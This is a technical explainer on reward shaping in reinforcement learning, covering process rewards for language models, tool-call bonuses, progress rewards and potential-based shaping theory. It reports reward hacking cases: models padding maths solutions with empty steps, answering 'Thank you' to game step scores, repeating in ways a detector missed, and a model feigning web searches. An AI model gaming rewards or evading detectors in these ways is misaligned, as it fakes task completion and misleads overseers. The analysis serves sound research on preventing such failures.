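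The runs with human judges are better evidence of anticipation. The judges were told to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, yet they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. As a result, the agent repeated fruitless behaviour in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Beamrider, however, human judges produced better results than the program, probably because their implicit shaping helped.

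Reward hacking persisted only when the learned reward was frozen. When judges kept comparing clips during training, they could mark down an exploit once it became common. This works if the exploit is visible in a clip of under two seconds, but an agent standing on a ladder might look reasonable for that long.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its learned reward favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, which is a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient leaves and yields no more reward, so the therapist collects the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. In another hypothetical, the designer wants a system to shut down, and the learned reward favours steps towards shutdown. The system can keep collecting that reward only while it stays on. Both examples have the two risky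 properties.

### When rewarding the steps does help

Conflation may be fairly harmless, or even useful, in some cases, because rewarding the states that people value should guide the agent to do the task as a person would. Marklund and colleagues reject this as a general claim. In their example with M = 1,000, the harm depends on how often the agent can return to the terminal goal.

| ε | Average steps per visit to the terminal goal | β above which stopping halfway wins |
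|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,002 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 3 | None |

Moderately conflating steps towards the goal with the goal itself does no harm if the agent can return to the goal every three or four steps, but even slight conflation does harm if returning takes a thousand steps.

The case for guidance is stronger when the reward is an advantage. Knox and colleagues trained agents in 100 grids. The agents learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantage. The learned advantage came from 100,000 error-free artificial choices, which are far cleaner data than people would provide.

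Guidance is also safer when the agent makes only one decision. Developers who fine-tune chatbots on people's preferences have usually treated each whole reply as a single action. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ to 0, so rewards can't accumulate from one reply to the next.

Even then, the guidance can mislead if the person's beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that the treasure grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. They will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. A program that has a correct model of the layout and interprets these choices as correct advantages will assign a large reward to the left edge.

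Marklund and Van Roy suggest fitting two functions to the person's choices, a reward and a value, and training the agent only on the reward. The person's mistaken belief then ends up in the value function, which can be discarded. They prove that the fitted reward ranks whole futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that the person judges each clip by consistent beliefs about what happens next, and that under those beliefs the starting state makes no difference in the long run.

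Another option is to show people whole episodes, so that they don't have to guess what happens next. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for preferences between full trajectories because this reduces the harm from a wrong model of how people choose. Each judgement takes longer, though, and gives less information about which steps were at fault.

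## What happens when a language model is rewarded for each reasoning step or tool call?

If a language model's whole reply counts as one action, it gets only one reward, so there are no per-step rewards to add up. But many developers now train language models to solve problems in steps, and some reward the steps. The response is then the episode, each reasoning step is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far.

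An outcome reward checks only the final answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key. It is sparse, since a response of several thousand words gets a single number. A process reward model makes the reward dense. It is a second model that scores each step, usually according to whether the solution is correct so far. If a response has $K$ steps with scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$, its return is

$$G=\alpha\,(s_1+s_2+\dots+s_K)+R_{\text{answer}}$$

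where α sets how much the step scores count. (Training usually also penalises the model for drifting far from the way it wrote before.)

The model controls when its output ends, so it also controls the number of steps, $K$. If scores run from 0 to 1, no step can lower the return and even a poor step raises it a little, so the scores act as a survival bonus that rewards the model for adding steps.

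The loop test needs a small change for language models, because every step makes the response longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. The equivalent of a loop is a step that the model can repeat without affecting whether its answer is right. If that step scores above 0, the model can keep adding to its total reward by repeating the step until it reaches the length limit.

### Empty steps in maths solutions

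In an early demonstration, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths questions and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each reasoning step earned at most 1. The original model solved 24.9% of the test problems, and rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.6%. When step rewards were added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and continued to worsen after that.

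The trained model wrote far more steps than before. One question asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The first five steps were short but sensible, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. By the end, each step was a single word or an emoji. "Step ready" scored 0.12, "Step nothing" scored 0.13 and an emoji scored 0.20. The response had a return of 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the response must have had at least 142 steps, even if the return includes a reward of 5 for a correct answer.

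The process reward model correctly gave these last steps low scores. But as with the always-positive formula in imitation learning, even a low score is higher than the 0 for stopping.

Padding didn't have to reduce accuracy, since the model could have earned even more by solving each problem properly and then adding empty steps. Presumably the step scores outweighed the reward for the answer. Padding could earn over 100 and a correct answer only 5, so training did little to preserve accuracy.

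Some useless steps also score highly, and the way Gao and colleagues made their training labels suggests why. A larger model wrote eight continuations of each partial solution, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. This label is close to the value of a state, because it measures whether the answer is still within reach. A step that repeats earlier work leaves the answer within reach, so it should score well. Adding up these scores therefore rewards the model repeatedly for staying in a good position, like the reward for waiting on square 9 of the corridor.

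To test this, Gao and colleagues took a solution to a word problem about baseball cards and padded it by adding nonsense such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. With the raw step scores, the nonsense and the repeated middle step each raised the return far above the original solution's.

Two common remedies did not reliably prevent this padding. The first divides each score by the number of steps, so that the total becomes an average. The padded solution still scored higher than the unpadded one when its last sentence was repeated enough times, because repeating a step that scores above the average raises the average. The second subtracts a penalty for each step, and it failed on all three kinds of padding. A penalty discourages only the steps that score less than the penalty, and one large enough to stop all padding would also discourage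 useful steps.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the scores. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything positive:

$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\,0)$$

A good step now earns 0 and a poor one earns a negative reward, so the model can't raise its total above 0 by writing more steps. Like ln D in imitation learning, the reward is never positive, so if anything it favours shorter responses.

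Delta uses differences between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1}&\text{if }k<K-1\\ s_{K-1}&\text{if }k=K-1\\ 0&\text{if }k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the reward for the answer already covers it. Everything between the first score and the last one used cancels:

$$(s_1-s_2)+(s_2-s_3)+\dots+(s_{K-2}-s_{K-1})+s_{K-1}=s_1$$

The table shows both applied to the five sensible steps from the sequence problem, with and without 100 filler steps that score 0.12 each. The value η = 0.9 is only illustrative.

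| Total from step scores | Five good steps | The same, plus 100 filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.78 | 16.78 |
| Clip | 0 | −78 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Delta's total contains only the score of the first step, but training still uses the other scores because the algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, not with the total for the whole response. From step $k$ onwards, the differences telescope to $s_k$, so each step except the last is credited with its own score plus the reward for the final answer. The scores of later steps can't add to this credit. In effect, Delta sets γ to 0 for the step scores and leaves it at 1 for the answer.

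In theory, Delta still leaves a small incentive to keep going, because ending the response earns no process score, while one more filler step earns its own score, even if that is only 0.12. Applying Clip first removes this incentive by making the filler's score negative. This may be why the combination had the highest accuracy, by a small margin, when the model always chose the most probable next word.

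| Reward in training | Accuracy, most probable words | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer + raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Answer + rescaled step scores, after two passes | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Answer + rescaled step scores, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Answer + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
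| Answer + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Answer + Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Rescaling the scores to a standard mean and spread evidently delayed the damage but did not prevent it. A designer who stopped after two passes might have thought rescaling had solved the problem.

Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse, but it is less clear that the step scores are then useful. Gao and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with the combined method. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, it changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the models chose the most probable words. With random sampling, all six models scored higher, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but most of the gain from training still came from rewarding correct answers.

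### The lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the collapse on the sum itself and replace it with a minimum. They took the idea from a use of process reward models that already worked well. To get a better answer without further training, developers often sample many responses, give each one the score of its worst step and pick the response with the highest score. Cheng and colleagues train the model to maximise the same quantity:

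$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(s_1,\dots,s_K)\big]$$

If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ receives that score as credit. Later steps get 0, since they can't have caused the worst step. Using the lowest score suits mathematics because a single wrong step usually spoils a solution, however good the others are.

They illustrate the difference with a response from their training runs. The first three of its nine steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with some mistakes. Their process reward model can give negative scores, so bad steps lower the sum, but the sum still fails here.

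| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely. Step 4 is good, with a score of 0.90, but it gets negative credit because of the mistakes that follow it. If the model had stopped after planning, its total would have been 2.71, more than the 2.54 for attempting the solution. Models trained with the sum learned to plan and never solve anything. With the minimum, no step gets positive credit in a response that contains a serious mistake.

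In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum. They multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then add up the results as usual:

$$s_i^*=\frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\,s_i$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight. They set $T$ to 0.1, which gives the response above a total of about −0.66 instead of −0.70. The rest of the training program stays the same.

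When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, was trained with the sum, training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th update, the model's average over five maths benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Adding rewards for verified answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training was stable for over 200 updates. The average reached 49.3% with process scores alone, 48.3% with verified answers alone, and 53.3% with process scores plus verified answers on a tenth of the problems. Training with process scores reached the same accuracy as training on verified answers in about 30% as many updates.

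The comparison between 30% and 49.3% is convincing, but the lead of 53.3% over 48.3% is less so. Nine tenths of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems, and each figure is for the best version saved during training. On two other base models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and the gains were spread more evenly across benchmarks. The main comparison is with the plain sum, so it doesn't show whether the minimum works better than Delta, which also stops later steps from adding to an earlier step's credit.

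### What the minimum did not fix

Padding a response with extra steps can't raise its minimum step score, so the model no longer gains by doing it. But the model can still gain by cutting steps, because this never lowers the minimum and a response with very few steps has little opportunity for mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues used process scores alone, the model eventually began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In one run, this started at training step 270, when the process reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment without verified answers.

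Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model scoring each step from the text up to that point, with no information about whether anything follows. "Thank you" contains no error, so it scores well as a first step, although it is useless as a whole response. Rewarding verified answers on a tenth of the problems fixed this, because a polite remark never matches the answer key.

In another failure, the model wrote its entire response as one very long step. The cause was the baseline, a number that many training algorithms subtract to judge whether a response is better or worse than usual. In an early version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step of the other responses to the same question once for every step. Suppose the other responses each have six steps and a total reward of 0.6, so the baseline is 0.1. A response that also totals 0.6 ends up with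 0 if it has six steps, −0.6 if it has twelve and +0.5 if it has one. The baseline therefore penalized every step, even though the reward contained no such penalty. They fixed this by subtracting a single number from the credit at each point in the response, so that the subtractions no longer accumulate with each step.

Rewarding verified answers can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In a run with the process rewards doubled, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, no correct response was highly repetitive. Then the model produced some long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so they received the full reward for correctness. Within five updates, repetition was widespread and accuracy had fallen sharply. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses flagged by a repetition detector, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector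 missed.

### Bonuses for tool calls and sub-agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run programs and edit files. Developers can also reward these agents for things that are easy to count, such as tool calls. For example, a developer might add a reward of 0.1 per search to encourage a model to check its facts. If a correct answer earns 1, eleven pointless searches earn more, for a total of 1.1.

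OpenAI's earlier research found that a training bug had accidentally rewarded GPT-5.1 Thinking for superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, presumably because a quick calculation earned as much reward as a real search and was easier to get right. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety documentation for the later model, lists this use of a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, which OpenAI classes as deceptive.

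Some systems have an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among several sub-agents working in parallel. Developers may add a bonus for parallel work because it saves time. The orchestrator can then start sub-agents that do nothing useful, because each one adds to the bonus. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls this failure pseudo-parallelism.

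The survey describes a reward with three terms: one for the task's outcome, one for parallel work and one for finishing sub-tasks. The third term is meant to keep an orchestrator from gaining reward by creating idle sub-agents, though it may not stop the orchestrator from handing out trivial sub-tasks. The weights on the second and third terms shrink to zero during training, so the bonus for parallel work only gets the model to try it, and by the end the model earns no bonus for extra sub-agents. A habit learned from the bonus early on may still take time to fade.

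Other systems in the survey reward a tool call based on whether the whole task then succeeds, not just whether the call itself worked. This removes the reward for unnecessary calls in failed attempts. But if each call still earns a fixed reward, a successful attempt with thirty calls earns more than a successful attempt with three.

A count bonus doesn't always lead to hacking. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) trained a model to split its reasoning into parallel branches and rewarded it for the resulting speed-up. The model could have inflated that reward with redundant branches, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that it did. They had capped the reward and given it a small weight so that correctness mattered more. They had also limited each attempt to 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and first taught the model sensible branching from examples. Because they used all these measures together,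 it's unclear which were necessary, but the cap alone would have kept the bonus from growing with the number of branches.

### Rewarding an agent for progress

Designers can measure how much of the task the agent has completed instead of counting its steps or tool calls. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) do this in *TEV* for long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's database from six months of messy sales files. They built 1,170 practice tasks by starting from a complete, correct result and damaging the files the agent receives. Because they know the correct state after every stage, a program can check the agent's work after each turn and score it with a potential Φ between 0 and 1.

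Φ is a weighted sum of the credit for each stage, and a stage can't get more credit than any stage it depends on. A correct summary table built on faulty sales data therefore earns nothing. The reward for each turn is the change in Φ. Unlike a written response, a set of files can return to an earlier state, so loops are possible again, but the rewards around a loop sum to zero. An agent that wrecks a finished table and then repairs it loses some reward and then regains the same amount.

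The untouched files have Φ = 0, so the changes telescope to the final potential:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{passes}]+0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

An attempt passes if the agent submits its work and a strict check accepts it. Passing is worth 1.25 in total, and failing is worth at most 0.25. The number of turns and the order of the work do not affect the reward.

The usual way to leave the best policy unchanged would be to set the potential to zero when the episode ends, so that every attempt gets the same total from the extra term. Hu and colleagues deliberately don't do this because their training method runs a group of attempts at the same task and credits each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails and gets 0, the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in 66% of groups of eight for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, and in 92% for one that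 succeeds 1% of the time. Even with the 24 attempts per group that they used in training, the figures would be 29% and 79%.

They checked this on the database task with 24 groups of eight attempts, half by the original 27-billion-parameter model and half by the trained one. None of the 192 attempts received any reward from the final check. The potential differed between attempts in every group, so training could still favour those that got further. In one group that they show in detail, an attempt completed the whole database but ran out of room before submitting it.

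With this reward, the training objective no longer always ranks policies by how often they succeed. Suppose policy A passes 10% of the time and its failures end with Φ = 0.9 on average, while policy B passes 20% of the time and its failures end with Φ = 0. A's expected reward is 0.125 + 0.2025 ≈ 0.33 and B's is 0.25, so training favors A even though B succeeds twice as often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the success rates differ by 20 percentage points or more. But on the two hardest benchmarks, their 27-billion-parameter model passes only 4% to 14% of the time, before and after training, and success rates that low can't differ by enough for the guarantee to apply.

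The potential also has to be accurate, because it is the only thing that training rewards in a group where every attempt fails. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yu Wang, which found that agents collapse in this situation if the extra reward doesn't match the task. To guard against this, Hu and colleagues ran 14 attempts at gaming each task's potential and kept the task only if all 14 scored 0. A trained agent may still find other ways to game it.

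Hu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model improved on all the benchmarks they report. On 18 long computing and mathematics tasks, the share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 17% to 28% (about three tasks to five), matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On a single attempt it solved 16%, compared with 28% for the two larger models. Hu and colleagues had designed some of their training tasks around this benchmark's format. On the computing and mathematics tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which they had not trained for, its single-attempt success rate rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.

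These gains come from the practice tasks and the reward together. To separate their effects, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards.

| Reward | Average score, one attempt | Average score, best of five | Solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6% |
| Final check only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Final check + level of Φ each turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 6% |
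| Final check + change in Φ each turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 11% |

Rewarding progress helped, and rewarding the change in Φ worked somewhat better than rewarding its level. But there were only 18 tasks, so 6% is one task and 11% is two. The agent rewarded for the level each turn also took longer and more often ran out of room before submitting. The comparison is a mild test of the level reward because Hu and colleagues used it with γ = 0, which meant no turn was credited with the rewards of later turns. With γ = 1, an agent could have finished most of the work and then collected a high Φ on every remaining turn without submitting.

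## Which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Hu and colleagues accepted that their progress reward could change which policy is best. Designers more often want a shaping reward that speeds up learning and leaves the best policy alone. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a reward term of the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

never changes which policies are best, for any bounded potential Φ, provided that γ is the discount factor in the return. They also proved that no other form has this guarantee in every environment.

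### Why every action loses the same amount

The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Klassen presents the proof. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

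$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

$Q^*-\Phi$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the environment with the shaping reward. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the new action values are the old ones minus Φ(s). All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 10 for arriving, stepping forward from square 9 is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 8.1. If the potential is the square's number, and 0 once the episode has ended, both values fall by 9, to 1 and −0.9, so stepping forward is still better by 1.9.

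The same shift applies to the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state, after which there is no more reward.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another proof, using visit counts. In a task that never ends, the discounted number of times the agent leaves a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of arrivals. The shaping reward adds γΦ for each arrival at a state and subtracts Φ for each departure, so these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ for the starting state, whatever the agent does.

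### What the word "only" covers

The other half of the theorem is that any term without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in the designer's own.

In Klassen's row of four states, for example, a bonus of 1.5 for stepping forward does no harm because each step also carries a penalty of 1, so a round trip loses 0.5 overall. If the penalty were only 0.5, a round trip would gain 0.5, and the agent would go back and forth forever.

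A designer who knows how the environment responds to actions can add a wider range of reward terms without changing the best behaviour. Grześ points out that, in an endless task, a term leaves the best policies unchanged if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Few designers know the transition probabilities of a video game or a robot well enough to use this set, which is why the general form is popular.

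### Two exits

The theorem is about the whole sum of discounted shaping rewards, which is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ when an episode stops at step $T$. The starting state fixes the second term, but the agent can often change the first by finishing in a different state.

Grześ gives an example with two exits, both one step from a state with a potential of 0.

| Exit | Reward | Potential | Total if the exit keeps its potential | Total if the exit's potential is 0 |
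|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 100 |

The second exit is the right one. But if the exits keep their potentials, the first gives the higher total whenever 990γ exceeds 100, or when γ is above about 0.10.

His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't work because the total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the state just before the exit, which the designer can also get wrong.

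Under the correct version, an agent that walks straight to the goal in the undiscounted corridor earns a shaping reward of 1 on each of its first nine steps and −9 on the tenth. The −9 cancels the shaping rewards from the first nine steps, so the whole walk earns 10, the same as before shaping, even though the last step can look like a punishment for arriving.

Without discounting, a shaping potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it has the same value at every terminal state and every policy reaches one. With discounting, even a shared positive value favours ending the episode early, because it is weighted by $\gamma^T$, which shrinks as the episode length $T$ grows.

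With γ = 0.99, a survival bonus of 1 per step is the shaping reward for a potential of −100 in every state, since 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. In a task that never ends, the bonus therefore leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In a task with endings, the potential has to rise from −100 to 0 on the last step, so the agent should get a reward of 100 for ending the episode. Designers who add a survival bonus leave out that final reward, so the bonus can change the best behaviour.

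With several agents, a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can also create a new equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Grześ shows this in a two-step coordination game whose outcomes are worth 10, 9 and −10. In the original game, no equilibrium leads to −10, because the first agent can always switch to the safe 9. A large enough potential on the −10 outcome creates an equilibrium that leads to it.

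### When the clock runs out

With a time limit, an episode can end in any state. Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero at whatever state the agent is in when time runs out, but keeps that state's usual potential in episodes that continue past it. In the corridor, an agent waiting on square 9 at step 100 loses the 9 points of extra reward it had collected.

Setting the potential to zero at a time limit is right if the learning algorithm treats the limit as a real ending. Some algorithms instead add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, as Reda and colleagues recommended for walking robots. That estimate already contains the shift of −Φ, which cancels the leftover +Φ at the cut-off. Such an algorithm should keep the normal potential there, because setting it to zero would give the agent an unintended penalty.

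### A potential is a first guess

The theorem describes the best policy, which the agent may reach only after very long training, or never. It doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave before then or that the agent will learn faster.

Wiewiora makes clear how little a fixed potential does. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate of each action value and corrects it after every step by a fraction α of the error:

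$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose one learner starts with all its estimates at 0 and gets the shaping reward, while another gets no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, they make the same corrections. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a step from square 4 to square 5 raises either learner's estimate by 0.1 × (0.9 × 5 − 4) = 0.05. The 5 and the 4 come from the shaping reward for the first learner and from the starting estimates for the second.

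Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s). Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates in the same state, so the two learners behave identically under those rules. Wiewiora suggests that in a small environment, the designer may as well set the starting estimates instead of shaping. This is harder with a neural network, because the designer can't easily set its initial output for each state.

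This also gives an intuitive reason for the theorem, because training eventually overwrites the initial estimates. But bad initial estimates can make learning much slower. When the agent has to find a goal, estimates that start too low can make the time to first reach it exponential in the number of states and actions. If the estimates start high enough and actions have predictable effects, that time is only polynomial.

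The ideal guess is the true value of each state. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell approximated it in a grid world where each step had a reward of −1, and a move went as intended 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. They used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, reasoning that a step makes about 0.8 squares of progress. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, say that potentials of this kind greatly improve training efficiency on grids but require knowledge of the task.

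### Why adding a constant matters

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding the same number to every potential can determine whether the agent learns anything, even though it doesn't change which states the designer prefers.

Let γ be 0.95, and let the potential rise by 1 with each step towards the goal. A step from 5 to 6 earns 0.95 × 6 − 5 = 0.7. If the designer adds 20 to every potential, the same step goes from 25 to 26 and earns −0.3, so the agent is penalised for moving towards the goal. If the designer subtracts 30 instead, the step forward earns 2.2, but a step back, from −25 to −26, also earns 0.3. The reward on the last step of the episode offsets these effects because the potential there is 0, but an agent that hasn't yet found the goal cannot learn this.

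What matters at first is whether trying an action raises or lowers its estimate. If all the estimates start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first try raises one only if the total reward for the step exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential so that every ordinary step earns an extra

$$b=(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}-r$$

where $r$ is the usual reward per step. An action then looks good only if its original shaping reward is positive.

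The first experiment used an ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. With starting estimates of 1 or −1, the agent didn't converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to stabilise, because the agent couldn't distinguish an untried action from the best one. Changing the starting estimates by only 0.01 fixed this by making untried actions look slightly worse.

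In a second grid experiment, the potential was based on the distance to the goal, and the only reward was 1 for reaching it. The agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when $b$ matched the starting estimates. For estimates that start at 1, the matching $b$ is 0.05.

A reward of −1 per step caused more trouble. With estimates starting at 0, $b$ has to be 1, which lowers every potential by 20 except at the end of an episode. Ending an episode anywhere then adds 20 to the last reward, even if the agent has run out of time. Some runs got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out, while the others learned very quickly.

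With neural networks, Müller and Kudenko compared only larger changes in $b$. They didn't try to match it to the starting estimates, because training can change the estimates even for states the agent hasn't visited. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of -1. With the car's speed as the potential, the agent learned reliably only when $b$ was 0 or 1, and 1 was better. In Cart Pole, where each step with the pole upright gives a reward of 1, every tested $b$ of 0 or below did better than no shaping, while every tested $b$ above 0 left performance close to zero. These results are averages of ten training runs. In theory, all the settings have the same best policy.

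### Turning advice into a potential

A potential assigns a value to each state, but people often find it easier to give advice about actions, such as "go right or down". Turning that advice into a potential isn't straightforward. If an expert gives one recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0, an undiscounted agent that follows the advice gets an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1.

Harutyunyan and colleagues let the agent learn the translation. Write $A(s,a)$ for the reward that the expert would like to give. Alongside its main estimates, the agent learns a second set, Φ, using $-A$ as the reward. Once these have settled, they satisfy on average

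$$\Phi(s,a)=-A(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s',a')\quad\text{so}\quad\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)=A(s,a)$$

The agent thus gets the advice as a shaping reward expressed as a difference of potentials. On the 20-by-20 grid, the advice that had trapped an agent in a loop now helped it learn faster than an agent with no advice. In the pole-balancing task, with episodes limited to 10,000 steps, the method beat all the alternatives.

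| Shaping reward | Steps balanced, all 100 episodes | Steps balanced, last 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 6,821 | 9,511 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 8,292 | 9,860 |
| Learned potential | 9,181 | 9,982 |

These are averages over 50 runs, with γ tuned separately for each method.

This result is suspicious because if the shaping reward equals the advice at every step, it also has the same sum around every loop, and a loop that gave the agent extra reward before should still do so. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the error. In the original proof, the shaping rewards telescope to minus the initial value of Φ, which is 0 if Φ starts at 0 everywhere. As Forbes and colleagues explain, this works for the first action of an episode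 but can fail for later ones. From time $t$ onwards, the rewards telescope to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which the agent has learned by then and which differs between actions. Subtracting different amounts from different actions can change which one is best.

It is less clear why the agent on the grid still reached the goal, but 100 episodes may have been too few for it to learn to follow the loop. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning with good advice, but showed that advice can lead the agent to settle on a worse policy, which the 2015 experiments hadn't tested.

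They derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but with it, good advice no longer speeds up learning, probably because the correction has to remove the preference between actions that the advice created. Their alternative, called policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. It biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading. Forbes and colleagues object that the advice has no effect later in training, so the designer has to decide how long to keep it.

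### Curiosity that the agent has to pay back

Curiosity rewards also don't fit the original theorem. The agent gets them for visiting unfamiliar states, and they depend on its whole history. An agent can end up exploring forever, or watching a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one.

Forbes and colleagues found a simple way to make such rewards safe. The agent collects them as usual, then loses the whole amount, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. Because every extra reward is eventually taken back whatever the agent does, curiosity can't affect which action is best. This works as long as the extra reward at each step doesn't depend on future actions. In a more general version, the agent loses each reward a fixed number of steps after collecting it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

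They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. An episode lasts at most 640 steps. The curiosity reward was 0.025 for the first visit to a square, half of that for the second, a third for the third and so on. With γ = 0.995, delaying the goal by one step reduces the goal reward's discounted value by at most 0.005, so an agent about to reach the goal gains by staying on its current square until the fifth visit.

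| Curiosity reward | Training steps until it solved the task | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not within 10 million | – |
| Never paid back | 6.1 million | 62.0 |
| Paid back at the end | Not within 10 million | – |
| Paid back at the end, average subtracted | 1.3 million | 51.2 |
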